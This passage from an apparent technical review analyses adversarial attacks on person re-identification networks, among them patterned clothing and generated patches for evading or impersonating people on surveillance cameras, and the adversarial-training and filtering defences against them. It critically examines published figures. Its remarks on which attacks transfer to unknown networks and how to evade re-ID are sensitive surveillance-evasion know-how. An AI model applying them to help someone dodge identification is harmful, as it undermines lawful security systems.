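Wang and colleagues collected a dataset for their tests, PRCS (Person Re-identification in Campus Streets), with 10,800 images of 30 people from three cameras. They attacked two networks trained to classify identities. One of them, called the pair-trained network below, was also trained to judge whether two images show the same person. Its rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 was 77.8%, and the other network's was 74.5%, both well below those of the best models at the time.

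The first tests were digital, with software pasting the patterns onto pictures of the attacker. Each of the 30 people took a turn as the attacker. The gallery held 12 altered pictures of the attacker from other cameras, plus images of the other 29 people and of 750 people from Market-1501. On pictures not used to craft the pattern, evasion reduced rank-1 accuracy to 4.2% for the pair-trained network and 10.4% for the other. The next table shows how often impersonation succeeded on such pictures.

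| Network | Source of the target | Target ranks first | Attacker still ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-trained | PRCS | 74.4 | 19.4 |
| Pair-trained | Market-1501 | 55.8 | 14.1 |
| Identity-trained | PRCS | 78.4 | 16.7 |
| Identity-trained | Market-1501 | 68.7 | 28.4 |

*Per cent of searches with the attacker's altered picture.*

Targets from Market-1501 were harder to imitate. Wang and colleagues attributed this to differences in people's appearance and in image style between the two datasets. If a search with the attacker's picture returns the target, an operator could suspect the wrong person. These tests don't show that a search for the target would return the attacker.

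In the physical trial, five of the 30 people wore printed patterns. Wang and colleagues photographed them at 14 positions, between 4.4 and 9.7 metres from one of the three cameras. Each query showed a wearer at one of these positions, and the gallery again included 12 pictures of the same person in the patterned clothing, taken by other cameras. The pattern therefore appeared in both the query and these gallery pictures, as it would for someone who wears the garment all day. The paper reports that evasion reduced rank-1 accuracy to 27.1% and that impersonation succeeded in 47.1% of searches. These figures are not directly comparable because the evasion result comes from the pair-trained network and the impersonation result from the other network.

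Two surveys of the field, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), repeat the paper's summary that rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to 27.1%. Neither number matches the detailed results. At each of the 14 positions, the rank-1 accuracy with the pattern and the reported drop add up to 100%, so accuracy without the pattern was 100%. The 87.9% comes from a different test of the same network, on the pictures of all 30 people in PRCS. The 27.1% is the average printed at the foot of the results table, but the table's 14 rows average 25.7%.

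The paper also gives two different figures for the drop. The figure in the table is 74.3%, which matches a drop from 100% to 25.7%. The figure in the text is 62.2%, which is exactly 87.9 minus 25.7, so it seems to combine the baseline of one test with the result of another. The corrected drop of 74.3% is larger than the one the surveys quote.

| Evasion, pair-trained network | Rank-1 | mAP | Similarity score |
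|---|---|---|---|
| PRCS, no pattern | 87.9 | 78.6 | 0.876 |
| PRCS, pattern pasted in | 4.2 | 7.3 | 0.479 |
| Physical trial, no pattern | 100 | 86.3 | 0.836 |
| Physical trial, printed pattern | 25.7 | 25.2 | 0.692 |

*Rank-1 and mAP in per cent. The third row adds the reported drops back to the results with the pattern.*

The pattern lowered the similarity score by 0.40 when it was pasted on, but by only 0.14 when it was printed and worn. The printed pattern still put a stranger first in most searches, because the gallery contained hundreds of other people and only one of them had to score higher than the wearer. In a gallery of a few dozen people, the wearer would probably have come first more often.

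An mAP of 25.2% also means the wearers had not dropped far down the search results. For example, if a wearer's 12 pictures were at ranks 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 48, average precision would be 25%, and an operator who looked at the first ten results would see the wearer twice. Even at the four positions where no wearer came first, mAP was between 16% and 19%. In the digital tests, by contrast, the mAP of undefended networks often fell below 1%.

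### How much the trial can support

Wang and colleagues ran 100 searches at each position, but all 28 rank-1 figures, for both evasion and impersonation, are multiples of 20%. This would happen if each of five wearers either always or never matched at a given position. The trial therefore seems to contain about 70 separate evasion results, one for each wearer at each position. The network matched the wearer in 18 of them, but the printed average of 27.1% would require 19.

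If the 70 results were independent, 18 matches would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 17% to 37%, but the results come from only five people, so the real uncertainty is greater. The impersonation results show how much figures based on five people can vary. No wearer passed for the target at 6.3 metres, but four of the five did at 7.2 metres and almost the same angle.

Distance seems to have weakened evasion. The network found the wearer in 6 of 40 cases at positions within 7.5 metres and in 12 of 30 cases farther away. The difference also appeared within two pairs of positions that shared the same angle to the camera, so angle does not explain it there. At 42 degrees, the network matched none of the five wearers at 5.4 metres and three at 8.1 metres. At 24 degrees, it matched none at 4.4 metres and two at 8.8 metres. Wang and colleagues attribute the two worst results, where the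 network matched three and four of the five wearers, to both distance and angle, because both make it harder for the camera to pick up the pattern.

The test did not compare the pattern with an ordinary print of the same size. This matters less here than in most tests, because the pattern appeared in both the query and the gallery, and a print that looks the same in both should help the network match them. An ordinary logo would therefore be unlikely to cause a fall from 100% to 25.7%.

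The conditions of the trial favoured the attacker in other ways. The attacker designed each pattern for one wearer, one network and three known camera positions. A fourth camera, for which the attacker had no photographs, could capture the pattern from an angle at which ρ is high, which would make the wearer easier to match. The same could happen if someone moved a camera or two cameras had nearly the same view. Wang and colleagues left attacks on unknown networks to future work.

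They also considered a much simpler way to evade re-ID, looking different in front of each camera, but rejected it because a change of appearance would attract the attention of human supervisors. That objection seems weak if the attacker can take off a jacket between two cameras, out of sight. Re-ID depends so heavily on clothes that this should often work, and it requires no knowledge of the network. The pattern has a clearer advantage in impersonation, where an attacker without it would need a copy of the target's outfit.

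### Patches that software pastes on

Wang and colleagues have to run a new optimisation for each wearer. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing avoid this by training one generator for all photographs. Bedfordshire Police supported the study, which dates from March 2026. For evasion, they train the generator to lower the cosine similarity between the embedding of the patched photograph and that of the original person, which is much the same aim as in the self-metric attack.

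Software pastes the patch at a random place in the photograph, so the patch can cover the head or the background as well as the clothes. During training, the software also randomly warps and blurs the patch to imitate real conditions. The generator takes the photograph as input, so it can make a different patch for each query, whereas the print on a garment is fixed.

The plain patches have a harsh texture that is hard to print and easy to notice. Claudel and colleagues therefore made a second, natural-looking kind with a pre-trained diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. Such a model first produces a compact code l, which a decoder converts into pixels. The attack adds a small change δ to the code:

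l̄ = l + δ.

Training leaves the diffusion model and its decoder unchanged and penalises large values of δ, which keeps the code close to l. The decoder produces realistic images from such codes, so the patch looks natural, but this restriction also rules out many of the most effective attack patterns.

The generator learned to fool OSNet, a compact network designed for re-ID. Claudel and colleagues then tested whether the patches transferred to a ResNet-50 that had not been used to train the generator.

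| Patch on the query | OSNet, known to the attacker | ResNet-50, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 / 100 | 72 / 97 |
| Random | 75 / 98 | 68 / 96 |
| Natural-looking | 5 / 9.2 | 43 / 87 |
| Plain adversarial | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0.4 / 5 |

*mAP / rank-1 accuracy in per cent on Market-1501.*

The random patch is a useful control that both physical trials lacked. It lowered the ResNet-50's mAP by only 4 points, so covering part of the picture explains very little of the damage from the plain adversarial patch. The plain adversarial patch reduced mAP as much on the unseen network as on the known one. Pixel changes limited to ε = 8 usually weaken somewhat when they transfer, but a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. The transfer test was also fairly easy, since both networks were trained on the same Market-1501 images with the same losses.

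Making the patch look natural weakened the attack slightly on the known network and much more on the unseen one. On OSNet, the known network, the natural-looking patch removed 94% of the original mAP, compared with more than 99% for the plain patch. On the unseen ResNet-50, it removed 40%, and the right person still came first in 87% of searches. According to the study's summary, its attacks reduce mAP from 72% to 0.4% on an unseen network, but only the conspicuous patches did this. An attacker who doesn't know the network and wants to avoid notice would have to use the natural-looking ones.

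*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as part of a three-way trade-off between an attack's strength, its inconspicuousness and its robustness to changes of scene or model. Wang and colleagues made a different compromise, leaving the pattern's colours almost unrestricted and relying on its logo-like outline to make it pass for decoration. They report no test of whether people found the clothes suspicious.

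The attack's strength also depends on the size of the patch. When Claudel and colleagues made the patch three times smaller, mAP under attack rose from 0.3% to 60%. They don't say whether "three times" refers to the area or the side length, and a third of the side length would leave only a ninth of the area. Either way, a print that covers a whole shirt front is likely to be far more effective than a badge. When the wearer walks away from the camera, the patch still fills the same share of the crop because the detector's box shrinks with the person, but the patch contains fewer pixels and loses detail.

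Some of the scores without an attack look unusual. OSNet's rank-1 accuracy of 100% is higher than the best current models reach on Market-1501, so the test was probably easier than the standard one. For example, it may have counted matches from the query's own camera. The study also lists a score for the "10th" match, which is 89% for the unpatched ResNet-50, below its 97% for the first match. This can't be ordinary rank-10 accuracy, which counts the right person anywhere in the first ten results and so is never lower than rank-1 accuracy. The column may instead show how often the tenth result is correct. The drop to 0.4% is large enough to be meaningful despite these doubts, but small differences from other studies mean little.

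The scores are also weak evidence of how a patch would work if someone wore it all day. Maps of the network's internal activity showed that almost all of it was concentrated on the patch, with little on the rest of the picture. In the simple model, this corresponds to a large b. With b = 3 and c = 0.8, a patch on the query alone lowers the cosine to 0.25. If the same patch is in both pictures and has the same effect in each, the cosine rises to 0.98. A patch that dominates the embedding would then make its wearer very easy to follow from camera to camera. Claudel and colleagues left physical tests to future work, and these would need the patch in the gallery as well as in the query.

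### Impersonation with a pasted patch

For impersonation, the generator of Claudel and colleagues receives a photograph of the target along with the attacker's. Training pulls the patched image's embedding towards the target's,

L_pull = 1 − cos(z_adv, z_t),

and a second term pushes it away from the attacker's own embedding until the two are sufficiently different. The generator needs no retraining for a new target.

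| Network | Patch | Similarity to the attacker | Similarity to the target | Similarity to a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 85 | 66 | 68 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 76 | 77 | 66 |
| FaceNet | no | 75 | 18 | 20 |
| FaceNet | yes | 69 | 48 | 22 |

*Average cosine similarity in per cent.*

On the ResNet-50, the patched image was about as similar to the target as to the attacker. On FaceNet, a face-recognition network, it remained much closer to the attacker. Claudel and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the similarity to the target exceeds a set threshold. By this measure, 54% of attempts succeeded on the ResNet-50 and 27% on FaceNet. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. Two strangers have a similarity of about 67% on the ResNet-50, so a threshold slightly above that would be easy to pass.

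A success by this measure is also weaker than a rank-1 match. On the ResNet-50, two ordinary pictures of the same person average 85% similarity, compared with 77% for the patched image and the target. A search for the target would therefore usually rank the target's own pictures above the attacker's. The patched image might still rank above pictures of most strangers, which could be enough if the gallery contained no genuine picture of the target.

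It is doubtful that these figures apply to whole-body re-ID. The 27% comes from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the study's conclusion mentions only that dataset for impersonation. It lists tests on large re-ID datasets as future work. The 47.1% from the 2019 physical trial therefore remains the main evidence that a pattern can make a search return a different person chosen by the attacker.

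### Physical tests since 2020

Few researchers have repeated the experiment with real clothes. A survey by Wei and colleagues lists 46 physical attacks, of which nine target person detectors and only one, by Wang and colleagues, targets person re-ID. That attack is also the only worn re-ID attack that *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes.

A literature search found only one later test in which someone wore the pattern, an infrared trial by Su and colleagues in which rank-1 accuracy fell to zero. If the print hardly showed in infrared, their task was easier in one respect than that of Wang and colleagues, because the print appeared on only one side of the comparison and didn't have to change its effect from camera to camera. The lower accuracy is therefore not necessarily a stronger result.

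The two trials involved eight wearers in total, and each tested evasion against a single network. Neither trial included the current leading models or a search across several days.

Related work on video suggests that printed patterns can work only within a narrow range of distances and angles. In *PapMOT* (2025), printed patches that made a tracker mix up people's identities worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera and generally within 15 degrees of it. The wearers in the 2019 trial stood farther away and at angles of up to 47 degrees, but the two attacks have different targets, so the comparison shows only that a range measured for one system may not hold for another. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends audit-like tests of whole systems that consider camera type, the passage of time, identity and realistic clothing together.

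*DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies a different physical threat, in which an attacker tampers with the training images so that the trained model mistakes anyone carrying a certain object for a chosen person. This attack requires access to the training data, whereas the patterns described above work against an untampered model.

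## Defences that retrain the model

The attacks described so far mostly targeted networks trained only on ordinary images. Adversarial training is a defence that shows the network attacked images during training, labelled with the right people, so that it learns to match them correctly. This makes attacks less damaging but lowers accuracy on ordinary searches. The published scores depend heavily on which network the test images were crafted against.

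### One optimisation inside another

Adversarial training combines two problems:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over r of L(x + r; θ) ], with no entry of r larger than ε.

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change r within the budget that most increases the loss L of a network with parameters θ. In the outer problem, the developer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low worst-case loss would limit the harm that any attack within the budget could do on the training images. In practice, developers approximate the solution with a few gradient steps. The network learns to resist the changes found this way, but a different attack may find worse ones.

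Adversarial training for re-ID usually uses different losses for the attack and for the model update. The attack alters an image to increase its distance from other images of the same person, and training then lowers the identity and triplet losses on the altered image.

The same parameters θ appear in both levels, so the worst change for a network shifts as the network learns. Offline adversarial training does not account for this shift, because the developer attacks a finished network once, stores the altered images and trains a new network on them. Online adversarial training repeats the attack at every training step, using the network's current parameters.

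Suppose a network is sensitive to two faint patterns. Pattern A moves an embedding by 1.2 and pattern B moves it by 1.0, so an attack on this network produces images with pattern A. A new network trained on these images may learn to mostly ignore A, so that A moves the embedding by only 0.1 while B still moves it by 1.0. An attacker with access to the new network can then switch to B, which is almost as effective as A was against the original network. In online training, the attack would have switched to B as soon as B became the more harmful pattern, so the network would have had to learn to ignore both.

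### A defence tested on old attacks

Bai and colleagues made an early attempt at an offline defence. They trained a network normally, attacked it with each training image in turn as the query, and added the altered images to the training set. They then trained a new network on the combined set to replace the old one. They tested it on gallery images altered with ε = 5 to fool the old network.

| Network and training loss | Unaltered, old | Unaltered, retrained | Altered, old | Altered, retrained |
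|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, identity | 77.52 | 76.69 | 0.37 | 74.14 |
| ResNeXt-50, identity | 78.21 | 76.74 | 0.46 | 76.23 |
| DenseNet-121, identity | 79.08 | 77.25 | 0.52 | 76.93 |
| ResNet-50, triplet | 67.86 | 59.87 | 0.21 | 57.45 |

*mAP in per cent on Market-1501.*

After retraining, the three networks with the identity loss recovered almost completely and lost less than two points on unaltered images, while the network with the triplet loss lost eight. But a retrained network has different parameters from the one used to craft the attack, so this is a black-box test by Bai and colleagues' own definition. It was also an easy test, because the retrained network had learned from images that the same attack had produced on the original network.

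Wei, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked the retrained network itself in *Towards Robust Person Re-Identification by Adversarial Training With Dynamic Attack Strategy*. In the results, which Zhou and colleagues reprint, a ResNet-50 with this defence scored 0.30% mAP under the furthest-negative attack with ε = 8, and one without any defence scored 0.20%.

The two tests also differ in budget, in the type of attack and in whether the query or the gallery was altered. The type of attack can't explain the collapse, because under the iterated metric attack, the kind Bai and colleagues had used, the defended network scored 1.41% and the undefended one 1.25%. The budget may explain part of it. Gong and colleagues tested offline training in a white-box setting with ε = 5 and found 41.3% mAP under the iterated metric attack, compared with 13.0% for an undefended network. They trained a separate network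 for each attack, and they re-ranked the results using each image's neighbours, which raised the scores under attack. Offline training may therefore give some protection at ε = 5 that disappears by ε = 8. The 74.14% instead measures how well a network copes with attacks on its predecessor.

### Making the attack afresh at every step

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch proposed the first online defence for re-ID in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*. Most metric attacks need guides, which are images to push the attacked image away from or pull it towards, so the training procedure has to supply them.

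GOAT (guide-sampling online adversarial training) randomly draws guide images from the training set for each image in a batch, uses them to attack the whole batch, and then trains the model on the attacked images. The number of guides determines the attack. With no guides, GOAT uses the self-metric attack. The fuller version uses a furthest-negative attack, with four guides showing the same person as the image being attacked and one showing someone else.

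In tests by Wei and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with this defence kept 8.57% mAP and 18.14% rank-1 accuracy under the furthest-negative attack at ε = 8. This is poor but far above the 0.30% of the offline defence. However, mAP on unaltered images fell more than with the offline defence, from 78.49% to 69.69%.

GOAT did much better against an attacker who had no access to the network. Gong and colleagues crafted mis-ranking attacks on a ResNet-50 and used them against a DenseNet. The undefended DenseNet fell from 72.2% to 15.8% mAP, while the one trained with GOAT fell from 66.9% to 46.4%. They also found that GOAT could reduce a network's accuracy on unfamiliar cameras. A network trained on Market-1501 scored 18.9% mAP on unaltered Duke images with ordinary training, but only 11.4% with GOAT. For networks trained on Duke and tested on Market-1501, the loss was only about one point.

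The dynamic attack strategy (DAS) of Wei and colleagues varies the attack's budget during training. With a fixed budget, the network trains on changes of roughly one size and may handle others less well. DAS raised mAP under the furthest-negative attack from 8.57% to 12.70%, and rank-1 accuracy from 18.14% to 24.85%. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same as with GOAT. At ε = 10, however, mAP with DAS was only 7.25%.

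### Training against a universal attack

Online training is slow because it has to attack every image again at every step. A universal attack avoids this because one learned change works on all images. *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2022) presents a stronger universal attack and a defence that trains on it.

The attack has two parts,

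x_adv = f(x) + δ.

Here δ is a fixed pattern of pixel changes, like the one in the group's earlier attack. The new part is f, which replaces each colour with a similar colour according to one rule for the whole image. For instance, f might make every dark blue slightly greener. The attack stores the rule for a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 colours and interpolates between them. Yang and colleagues chose this form because it resembles the colour differences between cameras, which already cause trouble for re-ID networks. The combined change must stay within ε = 8.

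They learned the attack on a plain ResNet-50 trained on Market-1501 and then tried it on other networks, including the strip-based PCB.

| Attack | Same network | PCB, Market-1501 | ResNet-50, Duke | PCB, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 68.0 |
| Colour rule | 18.1 | 22.4 | 15.4 | 13.6 |
| Fixed pattern | 0.6 | 60.4 | 5.5 | 51.7 |
| Both | 0.4 | 26.6 | 2.4 | 17.0 |

*mAP in per cent.*

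The fixed pattern transfers well to a new dataset but poorly to a new architecture, as Bian and colleagues also found. The colour rule is weaker on the original network but works about equally well everywhere. An attacker who expects to face an unknown architecture would do better with the colour rule alone than with the rule and the pattern together.

Yang and colleagues first learn the attack on an ordinary network, then keep it fixed while training a re-ID network on altered and unaltered images. Because the attack doesn't adapt to the new network, the method is closer to offline than to online training. Meta-learning is supposed to make up for this. It works as in the group's earlier attack, except that the trial step now changes the re-ID network, which then has to match altered and unaltered images of the computer-generated people in PersonX.

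The defended network scored 75.5% mAP on unaltered Market-1501 images, down from 78.2% for the original network. On Duke the drop was larger, from 66.7% to 56.2%. Under the combined attack at ε = 8, mAP on Market-1501 was 31.7%, compared with 0.4% for the undefended network. The defence also helped against attacks not used in training. Under the mis-ranking attack mAP rose from 19.2% to 72.1%, and under an earlier universal attack from 3.6% to 49.3%.

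The main test seems to have used a universal attack learned on the same ordinary network that produced the training images. The combined attack did more damage when Yang and colleagues learned it on other networks. The defended ResNet-50 kept 19.6% mAP against the attack from a network called AGW and 16.9% against the one from PCB. On the undefended ResNet-50, the attack from PCB was the weakest of the three. The defence therefore seems to have adapted partly to one particular attack. An attack learned on the defended network would probably do still more damage.

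The protection also drops sharply when an attack exceeds the budget used in training. mAP under the combined attack was 53.1% at ε = 4 and 31.7% at the training budget of ε = 8, but only 4.3% at ε = 12. The failures shown by Yang and colleagues suggest that queries with an extra object, such as a bag or a bicycle, are especially hard to defend.

Within these limits, the extra data and the meta-learning both helped. A model trained only on altered Market-1501 images scored 10.2% mAP under the combined attack. Mixing in PersonX raised this to 21.3%, and using PersonX for meta-learning raised it to 31.7%. Meta-learning also increased the time for each pass through the data from 31 to 271 seconds.

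### The dual-invariant defence

The dual-invariant defence of Zhou and colleagues returns to online training with the furthest-negative attack (ε = 5, eight steps) and adds four components. "Dual-invariant" means that the network should learn both features that an attack leaves unchanged and features that also work for people outside the training set.

The first component deals with unbalanced training data. Some people in Market-1501 and Duke appear in many more pictures than others, and some appear in near-identical frames from one camera. Zhou and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate pictures of a given person. They use it to add pictures of anyone who has fewer than a set number. If one camera supplied too large a share of someone's pictures, they also add some in the style of the other cameras.

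Furthest-negative softening, the second component, varies the size of each change and slightly adjusts the label. If x̂ is the attacked version of image x, the network trains on

x_adv = x + 1.5 · (1 − ω) · (x̂ − x),

with ω drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.8. The factor in front of (x̂ − x) then lies between 0.3 and 1.05, so a pixel that the attack changed by 5 ends up with a change of between 1.5 and 5.25. Like DAS, this exposes the network to changes of different sizes.

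The attack pulls the image towards the person whose embedding is furthest away, so the new label shifts a little weight from the correct person to that one. With the published settings, this is at most 0.7% of the total. Such a small adjustment probably matters less than the varying size of the pixel changes, although Zhou and colleagues don't test the two separately.

The third component is a discriminator, a small network that receives an embedding z and estimates the probability q(z) that it comes from an unaltered image. It learns by lowering

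−log q(F(x)) − log(1 − q(F(x_adv))).

The re-ID network learns to raise the same quantity by making the embeddings of altered and unaltered images look alike. If it succeeds completely, the discriminator always outputs 0.5. This term has a weight of 0.001 in the re-ID network's total loss.

The last component, self-meta learning, is similar to the meta-learning of Yang and colleagues but needs no second dataset. It divides each batch into two parts, a and b, in a ratio of three to one. The network takes a trial step on part a, which gives the parameters θ′ = θ − α∇L_a(θ), and training then lowers L_a(θ) + L_b(θ′). For a small step,

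L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − α · ∇L_a(θ)·∇L_b(θ).

The last term rewards parameters for which the two gradients point in similar directions, so what the network learns from some images should also help it with others.

### Where the improvement comes from

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 when the attacker has access to the defended network. The first four rows are from Wei and colleagues and the last three are from Zhou and colleagues.

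| Training | Unaltered | Furthest-negative | Iterated metric | Self-metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.49 / 92.01 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 1.25 / 1.95 | 0.27 / 0.26 |
| Offline, Bai and colleagues | 76.85 / 90.97 | 0.30 / 0.36 | 1.41 / 2.35 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| GOAT | 69.69 / 88.24 | 8.57 / 18.14 | 17.97 / 34.65 | 22.85 / 35.69 |
| DAS | 69.79 / 88.39 | 12.70 / 24.85 | 22.33 / 39.79 | 32.14 / 49.05 |
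| Online, classification attack | 64.24 / 85.48 | 26.18 / 47.86 | 27.86 / 50.36 | 36.32 / 58.22 |
| Online, furthest-negative attack | 67.20 / 88.00 | 28.38 / 52.26 | 33.97 / 58.52 | 45.38 / 68.74 |
| Dual-invariant | 68.50 / 88.21 | 31.99 / 55.17 | 37.61 / 62.02 | 50.13 / 72.60 |

*mAP / rank-1 accuracy in per cent, with attacks on the query at ε = 8.*

Under the strongest attack, the dual-invariant defence ranked the right person first in 55.17% of searches, compared with 24.85% for DAS. Its mAP was 19.3 points higher than that of DAS. The same network without any of the four new components (sixth row) led DAS by 15.7 points, so the new components added the remaining 3.6.

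That sixth row uses essentially the same method as GOAT, yet it scores more than three times as high as the GOAT row. The training recipe probably explains the difference. Batch size alone has a large effect. With batches of 32 images instead of 64, the plain method reached 30.72% mAP and 55.88% rank-1 accuracy, the latter slightly higher than the full defence's in the table. With batches of 256, its mAP was 23.12%. The full defence also gained from smaller batches and stayed ahead of the plain method at every size, by 2.3 to 3.6 points. The recipe matters more than any of the new components, so it is the better starting point for training a robust network.

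When Zhou and colleagues added the components one at a time, each raised mAP under the furthest-negative attack by between 1.1 and 2.6 points. These gains add up to 7.1 points, about twice the gain from using all four together, so the components' effects overlap. On Duke, the full set added only 2.3 points. Under the self-metric attack on Duke, each component alone made the plain method slightly worse, while all four together improved it by 0.3 points. Zhou and colleagues report the best of three runs without the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how many of these small differences are real.

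Zhou and colleagues found that mAP varied less from person to person with the balanced data than with plain online training, but the standard deviation across people was still 22.7 points.

### Does robustness disappear with the classifier?

Zhou and colleagues justify their design by claiming that adversarial training stores part of a network's robustness in the classifier, which re-ID discards after training. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. A ResNet-18 trained on attacked images classified 54.0% of attacked test images correctly. When they retrained only its classifier on ordinary images, this accuracy fell to 50.8%. For a ResNet-50, it fell from 53.1% to 50.2%.

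The classifier contributes to accuracy under attack, but the model kept about 94% of that accuracy after the classifier was replaced. The test replaced one classifier with another, whereas a re-ID system drops the classifier and compares distances, so the loss in re-ID could be larger or smaller.

Yang and colleagues trained their defence with the identity loss alone, the triplet loss alone, and both together. Under the combined attack, mAP was 15.4% with the identity loss, which relies on the classifier, and 26.1% with the triplet loss, which trains distances directly. Using both gave 31.7%. The identity loss may have done worse because part of the robustness it provides is lost when the classifier is removed, or the triplet loss may be better suited to a distance-based search.

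The table also compares the two plain online methods. Training on classification attacks was 2.2 points less effective than training on metric attacks against the furthest-negative attack and 9.1 points less effective against the self-metric attack, but it beat DAS in all three tests. Earlier experiments showed that attacks on the classifier are inefficient at disrupting a search, but a network that learns to withstand them also becomes considerably harder to attack through its distances.

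### The cost in ordinary searches

Every defence in the table lowers accuracy on unaltered images. According to Gong and colleagues, adversarially trained networks are robust mainly because they rely more on shapes and outlines. That would explain the lower accuracy, because clothing colour is among the best clues for telling pedestrians apart.

Market-1501 shows this cost at its mildest. The next table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained using the dual-invariant defence.

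| Dataset | Ordinary, unaltered | Defended, unaltered | Defended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 78.49 / 92.01 | 68.50 / 88.21 | 31.99 / 55.17 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 68.83 / 83.80 | 55.29 / 75.81 | 26.02 / 43.49 |
| MSMT17 | 48.10 / 76.63 | 23.38 / 49.78 | 10.58 / 26.65 |
| CUHK03 | 42.98 / 44.43 | 23.99 / 21.57 | 6.05 / 4.00 |

*mAP / rank-1 accuracy in per cent. The attack is the furthest-negative attack on the query at ε = 8.*

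The defence halved mAP on unattacked images from MSMT17, the largest of the four datasets, and reduced it by nearly half on CUHK03. Under attack, both defended networks were still far more accurate than undefended ones, which scored about 0.1% mAP.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often an operator expects attacks. Suppose a share p of all queries is attacked. On Market-1501, the defence lowers mAP by 9.99 points on clean queries and raises it by 31.79 points on attacked ones, so the average improves only if p is greater than 9.99/(9.99 + 31.79), or 24%. For rank-1 accuracy the threshold is 6%. On MSMT17 the thresholds are 70% for mAP and 50% for rank-1 accuracy. These averages treat all searches as equally important. An operator who cares most about the rare person who actively evades the system might accept the loss in accuracy on clean queries at a much lower p.

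After retraining, the larger ResNet-101 lost more accuracy than the ResNet-50 on unaltered Market-1501 images, falling from 86.06% to 70.18% mAP. Under attack it kept 32.11%, practically the same as the ResNet-50. APNet, the attention-based network, did better, with 73.26% on unaltered images and 37.39% under attack. *RobusTReID* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to a vision transformer and aims to avoid an obvious loss on unaltered images.

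Training also takes longer. On one A6000 graphics card, each pass through Market-1501 took a ResNet-50 about 21 seconds with ordinary training, 329 with plain online training and 546 with the dual-invariant defence. Over the 120 passes that Zhou and colleagues use, training takes about 41 minutes, 11 hours and 18 hours respectively. They describe the last two times as comparable. The lost accuracy is a more serious drawback than the extra training time, since a developer trains the model only once and searches are no slower.

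### New cameras and stronger attacks

Zhou and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and tested them on another, because a defence that works only on the cameras it was trained for is of little use to someone who buys a ready-made model.

| Training | Market to Duke, unaltered | Market to Duke, under attack | Duke to Market, unaltered | Duke to Market, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.08 / 27.65 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 25.18 / 53.47 | 0.31 / 0.42 |
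| Plain online | 16.51 / 29.35 | 4.47 / 10.89 | 19.54 / 45.25 | 6.27 / 17.67 |
| Dual-invariant | 19.07 / 34.69 | 6.17 / 12.88 | 21.87 / 50.12 | 7.87 / 21.91 |

*mAP / rank-1 accuracy in per cent, with the furthest-negative attack at ε = 8.*

From Market to Duke, the defended network kept 6.17% mAP under attack, and the right person came first in about one search in eight. That is much better than without a defence but too low for dependable searches. On unaltered images, adversarial training improved accuracy from Market to Duke but reduced it from Duke to Market. Gong and colleagues had found nearly the reverse for GOAT, with a large loss from Market to Duke and a small one from Duke to Market. The effect of adversarial training on accuracy with new cameras is therefore unsettled.

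All these robustness figures are upper limits, because an untried attack might lower them. Zhou and colleagues used three attacks with full knowledge of the network, each with 16 steps and a budget of 8 or 10. All three attacks existed before the defence, and the network had trained on the strongest. They did not design an attack against the defence itself, and they do not report tests with many more steps or repeated random starts, which the place-recognition study used to check for gradient masking. They cite Croce and Hein's suite of stronger attacks on classifiers but do not adapt it to re-ID.

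The choice of attack matters more once a network has some robustness. All three attacks reduced the undefended ResNet-50 to about 1% mAP or less, but the defended one kept between 31.99% and 50.13%, depending on the attack. A better attack could plausibly reduce its mAP well below 31.99%.

Two results suggest that the robustness is genuine. When the budget rose from 8 to 10, mAP fell to 24.80%, as it should under a stronger attack. Attacks crafted on other networks also did much less damage than direct attacks, whereas they might well have done more if the defence only hid useful gradients from the attacker.

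Those transfer tests are also the most encouraging result for a defender who keeps the network secret. Zhou and colleagues crafted attacks on six ordinary networks, including a vision transformer, and used them at ε = 8 against the defended ResNet-50. Its mAP stayed between 62.6% and 67.3%, close to the 68.5% on unaltered images. Plain online training did almost as well, with 60.4% to 65.6%, so this benefit doesn't depend on the new components. However, the tests were fairly mild, because they didn't include attacks designed for transfer, such as MTGA and AP-Attack, or surrogates that had gone through adversarial training.

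Zhou and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested against small changes spread over the whole image, not against patches. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so training on changes of around 5 or 8 per pixel gives little reason to expect protection against one.

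## Defences that filter or flag altered images

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary searches, and an operator who has bought a ready-made model may be unable to retrain it. The operator can instead use a filter, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before the network computes an embedding, or a detector, which flags queries that look altered.

### Fewer colours and smoother pixels

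Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested two low-compute filters on image classifiers. One reduces colour depth by rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. The other, median smoothing, replaces each value with the median of a small window around it. Zhou and colleagues list Wei and colleagues' results for both filters on a ResNet-50.

| Filter | Unaltered | Furthest-negative | Self-metric | Iterated metric |
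|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49 / 92.01 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 1.25 / 1.95 |
| Colour depth | 77.46 / 91.54 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 1.03 / 1.40 |
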